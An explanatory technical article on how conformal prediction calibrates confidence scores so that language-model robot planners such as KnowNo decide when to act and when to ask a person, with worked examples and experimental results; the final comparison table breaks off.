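# Confidence Scores for Conformal Calibration of Black-Box Language-Model Planners

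## How does a language-model planner decide when to ask for help?

A language-model planner is a large language model that proposes a robot's next action. It reads the user's instruction and a description of the surroundings, then writes an action in words, such as "put the plastic bowl in the microwave", which other software turns into movement. These planners handle loosely worded requests well because the model has learned a great deal of everyday knowledge from its training text. However, they word wrong actions as fluently as right ones, and a robot that carries out a wrong action can do damage.

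One safeguard is to have the robot ask a person whenever the planner is unsure. The robot needs a score for how strongly the model favours each possible action, and a rule for deciding from those scores whether to act or ask. Conformal prediction, a branch of statistics, supplies such a rule. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) brought it to language-model planners with a system named KnowNo.

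Their running example is the instruction "place the bowl in the microwave", in a kitchen with a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter. The instruction does not specify which bowl the user means, and the metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire. A scene consists of the surroundings, the instruction and what the user wants. In *AmbiK*, a set of 1,000 paired kitchen tasks for testing planners, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) call an instruction ambiguous if some step of the plan leaves several choices open and a wrong choice may have undesirable consequences. Ambiguity therefore depends on the surroundings as well as the wording. "Pick up the cup" is ambiguous when there are several cups on the table but clear when there is only one.

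A robot that always asked for help would never make the wrong choice, but it would annoy its user. Ivanova and colleagues expect a good planner to ask whenever the choice is a matter of taste, such as between a glass mug and a ceramic one. They do not expect it to ask whether to wash the vegetables before making a salad. They are more willing to excuse an obvious question when safety is at stake.

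### Where a planner's numbers come from

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a four-word vocabulary, in which "all" has probability 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. Because of this random drawing, called sampling, the same question can get different answers on different runs.

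A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before it converts them to probabilities, so a low temperature widens the gaps between the tokens' probabilities and a high one narrows them. In the textbook's example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and to 0.95 at temperature 0.1. At temperature 10, the probabilities of the four words are all between 0.23 and 0.27.

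A planner can use this material to give each candidate action in a scene a confidence score, a number that is higher when the model favours the action. In Ren and colleagues' illustration of the bowl scene, putting the plastic bowl in the microwave scores 0.44 and putting the metal bowl there scores 0.41. Putting the plastic bowl in the recycling bin scores 0.08, and putting the metal bowl in the landfill bin scores 0.03. The first two are nearly tied, but it is much less clear where to draw the line between sure and unsure. A designer who lets the robot act on any score above 0.9 does not know how often it will be wrong, because a confidence score need not be a true probability. A model may give 0.9 to actions that are right only six times in ten.

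### The calibration recipe

Conformal calibration sets the cut-off using scenes whose right action is already known. It looks at the scores the planner gave those right actions and sets the cut-off low enough for most of them to pass. The common version is called split conformal prediction because the scenes used to set the cut-off are separate from the data used to train the model. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the procedure for any predictive model. For a planner, the steps are as follows.

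1. Choose a tolerable error rate ε, for instance 0.2.
2. Collect N scenes and label the right action in each. These scenes are the calibration set.
3. Run the planner on every calibration scene, note the confidence score of the right action, and subtract it from one. The result is the nonconformity score, which is high when the model disfavours the right action.
4. Sort the N nonconformity scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it q̂.
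5. In a new scene, keep every candidate action whose confidence score is at least 1−q̂. The actions that remain form the prediction set.
6. If exactly one action remains, carry it out. Otherwise ask the person.

The "+1" in step 4 is a small correction for N being finite. Only the labelling in step 2 takes much work. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenes, which took about an hour and a half to label when each scene called for one action and about four hours when the robot had to plan several steps. They imagine that a household robot could gather its own calibration set by working alongside its owner for a while, with the owner explaining what he or she meant.

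For example, suppose nine calibration scenes give the nonconformity scores 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.55 and 0.80. With ε = 0.2, q̂ is the score at position (9+1) × 0.8 = 8, which is 0.55. The cut-off on confidence is therefore 1 − 0.55 = 0.45.

In the scene with the two bowls, the planner gives 0.50 to the plastic bowl, 0.46 to the metal bowl and 0.04 to everything else. Both bowls pass the 0.45 cut-off, so the prediction set has two entries and the robot asks which bowl to use. In another scene, the user says "Bring me a Coke", and the planner gives 0.97 to the only Coke on the counter. No other option passes the cut-off, so the robot fetches the can without asking.

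The choice of ε moves the cut-off, and with it the robot's behaviour. The same nine scores give these results:

| ε | Position in the sorted list | q̂ | Cut-off on confidence | Bowl scene | Coke scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7th | 0.41 | 0.59 | nothing passes: ask | Coke passes: act |
| 0.2 | 8th | 0.55 | 0.45 | both bowls pass: ask | Coke passes: act |
| 0.1 | 9th | 0.80 | 0.20 | both bowls pass: ask | Coke passes: act |
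| 0.05 | 10th, which does not exist | infinite | none | everything passes: ask | everything passes: ask |

In the top row, the prediction set is empty. KnowNo acts only when a single action remains, so the robot stops here too, but it has no shortlist to offer. In the bottom row, the user wants the robot to be right 95 times in 100, and nine scenes are too few to support that. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) sets the cut-off to infinity whenever ε is smaller than 1/(N+1), so the robot keeps every option and asks every time, even about the Coke. With 400 scenes, 1/(N+1) falls to about a quarter of one per cent.

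### What the guarantee promises

Coverage is the share of scenes whose prediction set contains the right action. The recipe guarantees coverage of at least 1−ε, whatever model produced the scores and however poor they are. Angelopoulos and Bates add an upper limit of 1−ε+1/(N+1), which holds as long as no scores tie. With nine calibration scenes and ε = 0.2, coverage lies between 80% and 90%. With 400, the upper limit is a quarter of a percentage point above the target.

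When a robot can ask for help, the coverage rate of its prediction sets becomes its success rate. If the set contains only the right action, the robot carries it out. If the set contains the right action among others, the person picks it. The plan fails only when the right action is missing from the set, and ε limits how often that happens. This failure is dangerous when the set contains exactly one action, because the robot then carries out that wrong action without asking. In the worked example, if the planner had given 0.60 to the metal bowl and 0.36 to the plastic one, only the metal bowl would have passed the cut-off of 0.45, and the robot would have put it in the microwave.

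The guarantee rests on two assumptions. The first is that new scenes come from the same source as the calibration scenes and that the order of the scenes carries no information. The second is that the person answers correctly when the robot asks for help. Moving a robot from the office kitchen where it was calibrated to a workshop breaks the first assumption, and a distracted user can break the second.

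The guarantee also covers only the choice of action. Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a mobile robot in an office kitchen with a target of 85%. The planner settled on a correct action in 87% of trials, but the robot completed the task in 76%, mostly because its movements succeeded only about 86% of the time.

Coverage is an average over scenes and is not guaranteed for any single scene. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of two groups that make up 90% and 10% of a population. A method that always covers the large group and never covers the small one has 90% coverage. In a kitchen, the large group might be simple fetching tasks and the small one instructions that involve a fire risk. A guarantee for every individual case, called conditional coverage, is impossible in general, so developers have to check how far a planner falls short of it. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal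 Prediction* (2025) treats that check as essential. The simplest version is to sort test scenes into groups and measure coverage in each.

An average success rate can hide cases where a planner does poorly, as one of KnowNo's kitchen scenes shows. The counter held a Sprite, a Coke and a bag of chips, and the instruction was to put the soda in the drawer, though there were two drawers, top and middle. The prediction set contained only one action, putting the Coke in the top drawer. The user meant the top drawer, so the trial counted as a success. Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the model's bias towards top drawers over middle ones. If the user had wanted the middle drawer, the robot would have used the wrong one without asking.

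Coverage also depends on which calibration scenes happen to be chosen. The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have collected, but the developer has only one. Angelopoulos and Bates show that, for a fixed calibration set, long-run coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters N+1−l and l, where l is (N+1)ε rounded down. With nine scenes and ε = 0.2, the parameters are 8 and 2, and about one calibration set in five gives coverage below 70%. With 1,000 scenes and a 90% target, coverage typically falls between 88% and 92%. KnowNo accounts for this variation by calibrating at a stricter error rate than the user requested, so that with 400 scenes the requested rate holds for 99% of possible calibration sets.

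### Longer tasks and several right answers

Many tasks take more than one step, and the basic method does not directly apply to them. What the robot sees at the third step depends on what it did at the first two, so the steps are not independent draws from one source. Ren and colleagues therefore treat the whole task as one calibration case, whose confidence score is the lowest score any correct action received. If the correct actions in a three-step task score 0.92, 0.61 and 0.85, the task scores 0.61. The robot then applies the resulting cut-off at each step. If the correct action with the lowest score passes, all the others do too, so the guarantee holds for the entire task. However, longer tasks have more chances for a low score, which lowers the cut-off. More actions then pass, and the robot asks for help more often.

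Sometimes more than one action is correct. A user who says "Bring me a cola" may be happy with either a Coke or a Pepsi. Calibration then uses the highest-scoring correct action, and the guarantee is that the prediction set contains that action.

### Counting the questions

A planner that puts every possible action in its prediction set always covers the right one, but it is useless because it always asks for help. Developers therefore compare planners with equal coverage by their set size and help rate. Set size is the average number of actions in the prediction set across scenes. Help rate is the share of scenes, or of steps, in which the planner asks a person for help. *CoFineLLM* (2025), which trains planners to produce smaller sets, reports both.

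A smaller average set size usually means a lower help rate, but not always. Four scenes with set sizes of 1, 1, 1 and 5 have an average of 2 and a help rate of 25%. Four scenes with two actions each have the same average but a help rate of 100%. In theory, if the confidence scores are true probabilities, no other method with the same coverage gives smaller sets on average than this recipe. That guarantee doesn't cover the help rate, which is what the user notices. Ren and colleagues leave a method that directly minimizes the help rate to future work.

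In a multi-step experiment from the same paper, a robot arm sorted toy food onto two plates according to a person's tastes, only some of which the planner knew. The target was success in 75% of trials. KnowNo's planner made the right choices in 76% of 50 trials, with an average set size of 1.72. It asked for help at 58% of steps, and at least once in 92% of trials. A planner that never asked was right in only 41% of trials. Another planner used the model's scores without calibration, adding the most likely actions to its set until their total score passed 75%. It asked at 87% of steps. Calibration therefore avoided many questions in this test, though the robot still asked for help at more than half of its steps.

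How often the planner still asks for help depends largely on the confidence score it uses. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call the choice of score "the single most important decision" in applying the method. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies it to a robot guided by a model that handles both images and text, and describes how a poor score makes the prediction sets too large, so the robot asks too often.

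### Three families of score

Researchers have mainly taken confidence scores for planners from three sources. The first is the letter probability. The planner lists the candidate actions as options A, B, C and so on, asks the model which is right, and reads the probability the model assigns to each letter as its next token. The 0.44 and 0.41 in the original bowl scene are letter probabilities.

Sampling frequency needs no access to the model's probabilities. The planner asks the model the same question many times and scores each answer by how often it appears. If the plastic bowl comes up in 11 of 20 runs, it scores 0.55. One of the methods Ren and colleagues compared with KnowNo was a version of this with 20 runs but no conformal calibration.

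Verbalized confidence is the easiest score to obtain, because the planner only has to ask the model to state its confidence, for instance as "80%". The 2023 experiments used only a crude form, in which the model labelled its own proposed action "Certain" or "Uncertain". A calibration procedure can use a percentage like any other score, but a two-value label gives it very few thresholds to choose from.

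## What must a confidence score get right?

Letter probabilities, sampling frequencies and verbalized confidences can all go through the same calibration recipe, which guarantees the same coverage for each. They differ in how many actions their prediction sets contain. Statisticians call the coverage guarantee validity, and they call a method efficient if its prediction sets tend to be small (Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues, 2016, *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction*). A developer who compares scores is therefore comparing their efficiency.

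### Why any score gives coverage

The argument for coverage assumes that the scenes are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Suppose a developer fixes the scoring method, then collects nine calibration scenes and a tenth, new scene from the same source. If the developer knew the right action in the new scene, the same method would give its nonconformity score, which would be equally likely to hold any rank among the ten scores. With ε = 0.2, the recipe sets q̂ to the eighth-smallest of the nine calibration scores. The new score is at or below q̂ exactly when it is among the eight smallest of the ten, which has a probability of 8 in 10. For N calibration scenes, the probability is ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉/(N+1), which is never less than 1−ε. Ties between scores can only raise it.

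This argument holds however good or bad the scores are. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the result for every score function, including any that a developer builds from other data, as long as those data are separate from the calibration set.

A pure-noise score is therefore valid. Suppose the planner gives each of four candidate actions a random number between 0 and 1, whatever the scene. The right action gets more than 0.2 in 80% of calibration scenes, so with ε = 0.2 the cut-off is near 0.2, and every action, right or wrong, passes it with probability 0.8. The sets contain the right action in 80% of scenes, but they hold 3.2 of the four actions on average. The robot acts without asking in about one scene in forty, and in three quarters of those it takes a wrong action.

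A constant score is valid too. If every action in every scene scores 0.5, all the calibration scores are 0.5 and so is the cut-off. Every action therefore passes, coverage is 100%, and the robot asks whenever it has more than one candidate.

### Ranking actions across scenes

A good score makes prediction sets small by keeping wrong actions below the cut-off. The same cut-off applies to every scene, so a wrong action should score below the right actions in other scenes as well as its own. Vovk and colleagues state formally that the sets depend only on how the score orders all the examples, where an example is a scene paired with an action.

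In a hypothetical kitchen, every scene offers a planner two actions. Half the scenes are easy, and the user nearly always wants the action the planner prefers. The other half are ambiguous, and the user wants the preferred action only slightly more often than the other one. Two confidence scores for this kitchen agree on which action ranks first in each scene.

| | Easy scenes | Ambiguous scenes | Robot's behaviour with a cut-off of 0.4 |
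|---|---|---|---|
| First score | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.55 / 0.45 | asks only in ambiguous scenes |
| Second score | 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.55 / 0.45 | asks in every scene |

A planner that always carried out its preferred action would do equally well with either score, but one that asks for help does far better with the first. The second score gives the wrong action in an easy scene 0.45, which is also what a right action often gets in an ambiguous scene, so no cut-off can accept the right action and reject the wrong one.

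A score can rank the right action first in every scene and still cause needless questions. Suppose the planner has four options in some scenes, scored 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20, and two in others, scored 0.55 and 0.45, and the first option listed is always right. If four-option scenes are common, the cut-off must drop to 0.40 to include their right actions. The wrong action scored 0.45 then passes too, so the robot asks a question in every two-option scene.

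*Judgment-Grounded Expansion for Peer Review Generation* (2026) uses conformal prediction to shortlist candidate text for peer reviews. It leaves two likelihood-based scores out of the calibration on raw values because those values were not comparable from one case to the next, although the scores had been useful for ranking candidates within a case.

One remedy is to rescale the scores scene by scene. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to estimate from a prompt's text how high a right answer's nonconformity score is likely to be. They divided each nonconformity score by this estimate before calibrating. Dividing every score in a scene by the same number keeps their order and changes only how they compare with scores in other scenes. When they calibrated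 a language model's statements about inventions and landmarks together, a single cut-off covered the inventions too often and the landmarks too rarely. Rescaling brought both groups closer to the target, and it brought the same improvement on multiple-choice questions. However, they compared only how even the coverage was, and a planner with more even coverage does not necessarily ask fewer questions.

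### Which transformations change the sets

Because only the order of the scores matters, a developer can apply any strictly increasing function to the final confidence score without changing any prediction set. The cut-off changes with the scores. In the bowl scene, the plastic bowl scored 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.46, and the cut-off was 0.45. If the planner squared every score, calibration would set the cut-off at 0.2025, and the bowls would still pass with scores of 0.25 and 0.2116. For the same reason, using one minus the probability, the negative of its logarithm or its reciprocal as the nonconformity score gives the same prediction sets.

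This limits what a developer can gain by adjusting the scores to match how often the actions are right. Suppose that actions scored 0.9 are right six times in ten, and the developer converts every score with a fixed table that turns 0.9 into 0.6. The new scores are better estimates for a person to read, but if the table keeps the scores in the same order, the robot asks exactly the same questions as before.

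Temperature scaling can behave differently, because it acts one step earlier, on the model's raw scores for the options, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one. With two options, the new probability of an action depends only on its old probability and rises with it, so the sets stay the same. With three or more, it also depends on how the remaining probability is spread among the other options, and that varies from scene to scene. The order across scenes can then change:

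| | Right action | Wrong action | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene 1, temperature 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Scene 2, temperature 1 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Scene 1, temperature 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.48 | under 0.01 |
| Scene 2, temperature 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

At temperature 1, any cut-off that admits the right action in scene 2 also admits the wrong action that scores 0.48 in scene 1, so the robot has to ask in scene 1. At temperature 0.5, a cut-off of 0.50 admits only the two right actions.

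In practice, this seems to matter very little for the single cut-off. Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, tested six combinations of image classifier and dataset at a coverage target of 90%. Setting the temperature to make each classifier's probabilities as accurate as possible changed the average set size by at most 0.07, for instance from 1.95 to 1.92 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

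### When are the sets as small as possible?

Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016) showed in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* which score gives the smallest sets on average. Let p(y|x) be the true probability that y is the right action, given everything the planner knows about scene x. Among all methods whose sets miss the right action with probability at most ε, the one that keeps every action with p(y|x) ≥ t gives the smallest sets on average, where t is the same threshold for all scenes. The theorem assumes that the true probabilities of right actions do not pile up at exactly t.

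The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result on statistical tests. Each action admitted to a set adds one entry and adds coverage equal to its probability of being right. The target coverage is therefore reached with the fewest entries by admitting the most probable actions first, whichever scenes they belong to.

Suppose the kitchen's scores are true probabilities, 0.95/0.05 in easy scenes and 0.55/0.45 in ambiguous ones. Including only the preferred action in each scene gives 75% coverage with one action per scene. To reach a 90% target, the best next step is to add the 0.45 action in the ambiguous scenes, which raises coverage to 97.5% and the average set size to 1.5. Adding the 0.05 action in the easy scenes instead would increase the average size just as much but raise coverage to only 77.5%.

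The premise requires the probabilities to be correct for each action in each scene, which is a much stronger condition than being correct on average. In the same kitchen, the preferred action is right in 75% of all scenes. Giving it a score of 0.75 and the other action 0.25 in every scene would therefore be accurate on average, and a developer who checked the scores against the outcomes would find no error. But the scores would be the same in easy and ambiguous scenes, and at a target of 80% the robot would ask every time.

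Vovk and colleagues show that a score whose values are not probabilities also reaches the same minimum if it ranks all scene-action pairs in the same order as the true probabilities do.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for a planner. Ren and colleagues suggest that a language model's own probabilities may be a good approximation, since training on large amounts of text rewards accurate probabilities. This is a reason to hope for small prediction sets but far from a guarantee, because the training text does not record which bowl this user wants.

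The optimal method can also return empty sets, which happens when the tolerated error rate is high and most scenes are easy. Sadinle and colleagues offer two repairs. One fills each empty set with the single most likely answer. The other gradually lowers the thresholds until no set is empty, and they recommend it when it is important to find ambiguous cases. For a robot, the first repair would be a bad choice. In the bowl scene with ε = 0.3, neither bowl passed the cut-off and the robot stopped. With the repair, it would microwave the plastic bowl without asking, although the metal bowl scored almost as high.

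### Cumulative scores

A method that minimizes average set size leaves actions out of its sets in hard scenes, where coverage takes more entries. Suppose four scenes in five are easy, with two actions whose true probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. The fifth is hard, with one action at 0.40 and four others at 0.15 each. At a coverage target of 80%, the single cut-off is 0.40. Only the top action passes in either kind of scene, so the robot never asks for help. It is right 84% of the time overall but wrong 60% of the time in the hard scenes.

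Cumulative scores, also called adaptive scores, address this weakness. The planner sorts the actions from most to least probable, and an action's nonconformity score is its own probability plus the probabilities of all actions ranked above it. These running totals are 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.85 and 1.00 in the hard scenes, and 0.95 and 1.00 in the easy scenes. Calibration at the same 80% target sets the cut-off at 0.95. The easy scenes keep one action and the hard ones keep four, so the robot asks in every hard scene and no easy one. The average set size rises from 1 to 1.6, and coverage in the hard scenes rises from 40% to 85%.

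This basic form is called adaptive prediction sets (APS). It can produce large sets because a model often spreads a little probability over many unlikely options, so the running total rises slowly as they are added. A variant called RAPS adds a penalty for each place an action ranks below a chosen cutoff, to keep these unlikely options out of the set.

Dabah and Tirer's tests measure the trade-off between small sets and even coverage across categories. With one of the ImageNet classifiers, the single cut-off gave 1.95 labels per set, RAPS 2.71 and APS 6.34. In the 5% of categories whose coverage was furthest from the 90% target, the average gap was 23 percentage points for the single cut-off, 18 for RAPS and 16 for APS.

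Temperature also affects cumulative scores much more than the single cut-off. The classifiers were overconfident, so the temperature that corrected them was above 1 and flattened the probabilities. This increased the average APS set on ImageNet from 6.34 to 11.1 labels, while the gap in the worst categories shrank from 16 to 14 points. *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?* (2024) explains the effect theoretically, showing that a lower temperature reduces the average size of APS sets. A developer who corrects a planner's overconfidence with temperature scaling and then uses a cumulative score can expect longer shortlists.

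A planner with five options has a much shorter tail than a classifier with 1,000 categories, so the increase in set size should be smaller. The benefit is similar, because the robot asks for help more often in the scenes where its first guess is least reliable.

### Fewer options or fewer questions?

Ren and colleagues define their goal of minimal help as the smallest average number of options shown to the person. This goal can conflict with asking the fewest questions. Sets of 1, 2 and 2 actions have a smaller average size than sets of 1, 1 and 4, but they cause twice as many questions.

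Using the true probabilities as the score gives the smallest average set size, but it does not always minimize the number of questions. Vovk and colleagues prove this with a small example that can be adapted to a robot. Suppose a user says "Bring me a drink", and the true probabilities are 0.5 for Coke, 0.3 for Sprite and 0.2 for water. The target coverage is 80%. Scoring by the true probabilities keeps Coke and Sprite every time, so the robot always asks. A different score keeps all three drinks in a random 60% of cases and only Coke in the other 40%. Its coverage is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the robot asks in only 60% of cases, although the average set size rises from 2 to 2.2.

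The two planners fail equally often but in different ways. When the first fails, a user who wants water sees a list without it and can stop the robot. When the second fails, the robot brings a Coke that nobody asked for. The first planner's extra questions may be worth having in a kitchen with a metal bowl and a microwave. Vovk and colleagues separately object that minimizing the share of sets with several entries rewards "strategic behaviour", such as ignoring large differences among all the options below the top one. The conflict disappears when a scene has only two options, because the true probabilities are then optimal on both counts.

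Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2025), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, designed a score to minimise a weighted sum of the share of sets with more than one entry and the average set size. If set size gets all the weight, the result is the ordinary single cut-off. If it gets none, the top action always enters the set, and all the others join it only when the top action's probability is below a threshold, so the robot either acts or reads out the complete list.

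The scores were tested on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions, using the probabilities that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, assigned to the answer letters. The target was 95% coverage, and the results are averages over 100 random splits of the questions.

| Score | Average set size | Share of sets with more than one entry |
|---|---|---|
| Single cut-off | 2.43 | 67.5% |
| Cumulative with penalty (RAPS) | 2.60 | 77.9% |
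| Balanced score | 2.48 | 58.7% |
| Top option or full list | 2.63 | 54.4% |

Empty sets were extremely rare in the experiments, so the last column is close to the help rate of a planner that asks whenever more than one option remains. With the balanced score, such a planner would ask about nine fewer questions per hundred than with the single cut-off, and its sets would be only 0.05 entries larger on average. RAPS would add about ten questions. All four scores use the same letter probabilities, so these differences come entirely from how the scores are computed from them. The gains might be different for household instructions, because exam questions have one right answer and no user with private wishes. Still, a developer can try the balanced score on an existing planner without querying the model again.

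### Why tuning needs its own scenes

Several of these methods have settings that a developer chooses by looking at data, such as a temperature, the penalty in RAPS, or the weight on set size in the balanced score. A planner that combines two scores, such as a letter probability and a sampling frequency, also needs a weight for each. The coverage argument requires the scoring method to be fixed before calibration. If the developer picks the settings that work best on the calibration scenes, the score is fitted to those scenes but not to the new one. Right actions will then tend to score a little better in the calibration scenes than elsewhere, so the cut-off will be a little too strict and coverage can fall below the target.

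The standard solution is to tune on one part of the labelled scenes and calibrate on another. Wang and colleagues used 4,000 MMLU questions to choose their weight and 5,000 others to calibrate. Rubashevskii and colleagues used 30% of their data to fit the rescaling, 40% to calibrate and 30% to test.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much coverage is lost when the same data is used for both tuning and calibration, in *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction*. With 1,000 calibration images and a 90% target, the loss was small for methods with few settings, including temperature scaling, RAPS and weighted combinations of scores. It was large for methods with many, such as those that apply a separate correction to every category or retrain part of the network. The loss grew with the number of settings and shrank as the calibration set grew. *SpeedCP* (2025) reports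 a similar comparison for a method with two settings. Tuning on the full calibration set gave set sizes similar to those from splitting it in half, and distorted coverage only slightly.

A planner's calibration set is usually smaller than any of these, so the reassurance applies only in part. Tuning one mixing weight on KnowNo's 400 calibration scenes would probably do little damage, but the developer could no longer cite the guarantee. Splitting the scenes between tuning and calibration makes coverage less precise. At a target of 80%, a planner's long-run coverage typically strays about 2 percentage points from the target with 400 calibration scenes, and nearly 3 with 200. Since a single weight needs few scenes to tune, using 100 for tuning and 300 for calibration loses less precision than an even split.

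Tuning also includes choices that involve no formula. A developer who tries ten wordings of the planner's prompt on the calibration scenes and keeps the one that leads to the fewest questions has tuned the score on those scenes and needs new scenes to calibrate it.

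## How does the probability of a multiple-choice letter become a score?

Ren and colleagues present each of KnowNo's decisions to the model as a multiple-choice exam question, which takes two queries.

### From an instruction to five numbers

The first query produces the options. Its prompt describes an office kitchen, gives four example scenes with four possible actions each, and ends with the current scene and instruction. The examples show the model that the four actions it writes should differ in meaning. "Open the top drawer and put the sponge in it" and "put the sponge in the top drawer by first opening it" are the same action, so listing both would waste an option.

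In one scene, the counter holds a Coke, a bottled tea and a Pepsi, and the user says "Put the Coke in the drawer please." The model writes four actions: pick up the Coke, put the Coke in the top drawer, put the Coke in the bottom drawer, and pick up the Pepsi. The planner adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", for scenes where all four are wrong, then shuffles the five and labels them A to E. In this scene, the prompt mentions a top and a middle drawer but no bottom one. If the user wants the middle drawer, only the fifth option is right.

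The second query shows the scene with the five lettered options and asks for the correct one as a single letter. It contains no example scenes. The planner doesn't need the model's written reply. It reads the probability of each of the five letters as the next token and divides it by their sum:

score(A) = P(A) / [P(A) + P(B) + P(C) + P(D) + P(E)]

The other letters get their scores the same way, so the five scores add up to one. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with a counter that holds an apple and a dirty sponge. The user says, "It is rotten. Can you dispose of it?"

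| Option | Score |
|---|---|
| A: put the dirty sponge in the landfill bin | 0.20 |
| B: put the apple in the compost bin | 0.56 |
| C: put the apple in the landfill bin | 0.12 |
| D: put the dirty sponge in the compost bin | 0.08 |
| E: an option not listed here | 0.04 |

At the cut-off of 0.21 from the same illustration, only the apple in the compost bin passes, so the robot acts, although the sponge in the landfill bin misses the cut-off by just 0.01.

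When several options pass, the planner turns them into a question. In the kitchen tests, the language model wrote the question from the prediction set. In the food-sorting test, simple rules turned a choice between two plates into "Do you like peanut butter or not?"

A planner can skip the first query if the robot has a fixed list of skills. *Safe Task Planning for Language-Instructed Multi-Robot Systems using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) presents S-ATLAS, a planner for robot teams that scores every combination of skill and object and then calibrates as KnowNo does. S-ATLAS handles one robot at a time to keep the list short. Three robots with ten possible actions each have 1,000 joint plans, but handling them one at a time requires only 30 scores.

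### Why not score the whole sentence?

A language model can also assign a probability to a complete action without using letters, but this probability makes a poor confidence score. It is the product of the probabilities of the action's tokens, each given the tokens before it.

One reason is that longer sentences tend to get lower probabilities, because every extra token multiplies the product by a number below one. If every token has probability 0.8, a six-token action scores 0.26 and a twelve-token action 0.07, however well each fits the instruction. Since the same cut-off applies to all scenes, it must be low enough to admit right actions that are long, and short wrong actions then pass as well.

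The probability of a full sentence depends on its length and wording as well as on the action it describes. A model may put nearly all its probability on placing the sponge in the top drawer, but that probability is divided among all the ways of saying so, and each sentence gets a low score. Letters avoid both problems because each one is a single token and the model has already fixed the wording of the options.

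Ren and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm that moves coloured blocks and bowls on a table. The instructions contained three kinds of ambiguity. Attribute ambiguity is an unusual name for an object, such as "receptacle" for a bowl. Numeric ambiguity is a vague quantity, such as "a few blocks". Spatial ambiguity is a vague position, such as "next to the green bowl" when the user wants the block on a particular side.

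All the methods used the same generated options and the same calibration, with ε = 0.15. Two of them replaced the letter probability with a sentence score. One used the raw product of the token probabilities, and the other used perplexity, which corrects for length by averaging over tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative mean log-probability of the tokens, so a lower value means a more probable sentence. Each cell below gives the average set size and the help rate.

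| Ambiguity | Variance of option length | Letter probability | Sentence probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 1.52 | 1.18 / 18% | 1.33 / 32% | 1.35 / 36% |
| Spatial | 2.81 | 2.23 / 69% | 2.50 / 82% | 2.67 / 88% |
| Numeric | 8.51 | 2.17 / 79% | 4.06 / 100% | 4.06 / 100% |

The sentence scores did worst on numeric ambiguity, where the options differ most in length. For example, when the user asks for "a handful of receptacles", one option names two bowls and a longer one names three. With either sentence score, the average prediction set held about four of the five options, and the robot asked for help every time.

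Perplexity corrects for length, but it did no better than the raw product of token probabilities in any of the three settings, so length was probably not the whole problem. Ren and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice format also gets more accurate confidence from the model. The attribute results support them, since sentence scores nearly doubled the help rate there even though option lengths hardly varied.

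Averaging over tokens also introduces a length bias. Suppose a model is unsure about only one token in an action, which has probability 0.2, and every other token has probability 0.95. The product of the token probabilities is 0.15 for a six-token version and 0.11 for a twelve-token version, so it favours the short one. The geometric mean per token is 0.73 for the short version and 0.83 for the long one, so it favours the long one, because the easy tokens dilute the doubtful one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, likewise found that models treat answer labels of different lengths inconsistently even after standard length normalization.

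### KnowNo against Simple Set

The main comparison in the KnowNo experiments keeps the letter probabilities the same and changes how the planner uses them. The alternative method, Simple Set, is uncalibrated and adds the most likely options in order until their combined score passes the target. In the apple scene with a target of 80%, the first two options reach only 0.76, so Simple Set adds a third and the robot asks for help, whereas KnowNo would have put the apple in the compost bin.

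Ren and colleagues ran each method for 200 simulated trials on each of three kinds of ambiguity. With a target success rate of 85%, KnowNo came closest to the target overall, and the other methods missed it by more as the instructions became more ambiguous. They then varied the target, from 75% to 99% for KnowNo and from 40% to 99% for Simple Set, and plotted success against the help rate. KnowNo needed less help for the same success rate, and the gap grew with ambiguity, reaching 24% at some success levels. The paper's summary gives a reduction in help of 10 to 24% compared with methods without a guarantee, but the introduction to the conference version gives 10 to 15%. Apart from Simple Set, the competing methods used repeated runs or the model's own statements of uncertainty.

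Ren and colleagues compared Simple Set and KnowNo on real robots at equal planning success, using the setting at which Simple Set made as many planning errors as KnowNo in simulation.

| Test | Method | Requested success | Correct plans | Average set size | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 1.72 | 58% of steps |
| Sorting toy food | Simple Set | 58% | 76% | 2.04 | 72% of steps |
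| Office kitchen | KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 2.22 | 67% of scenes |
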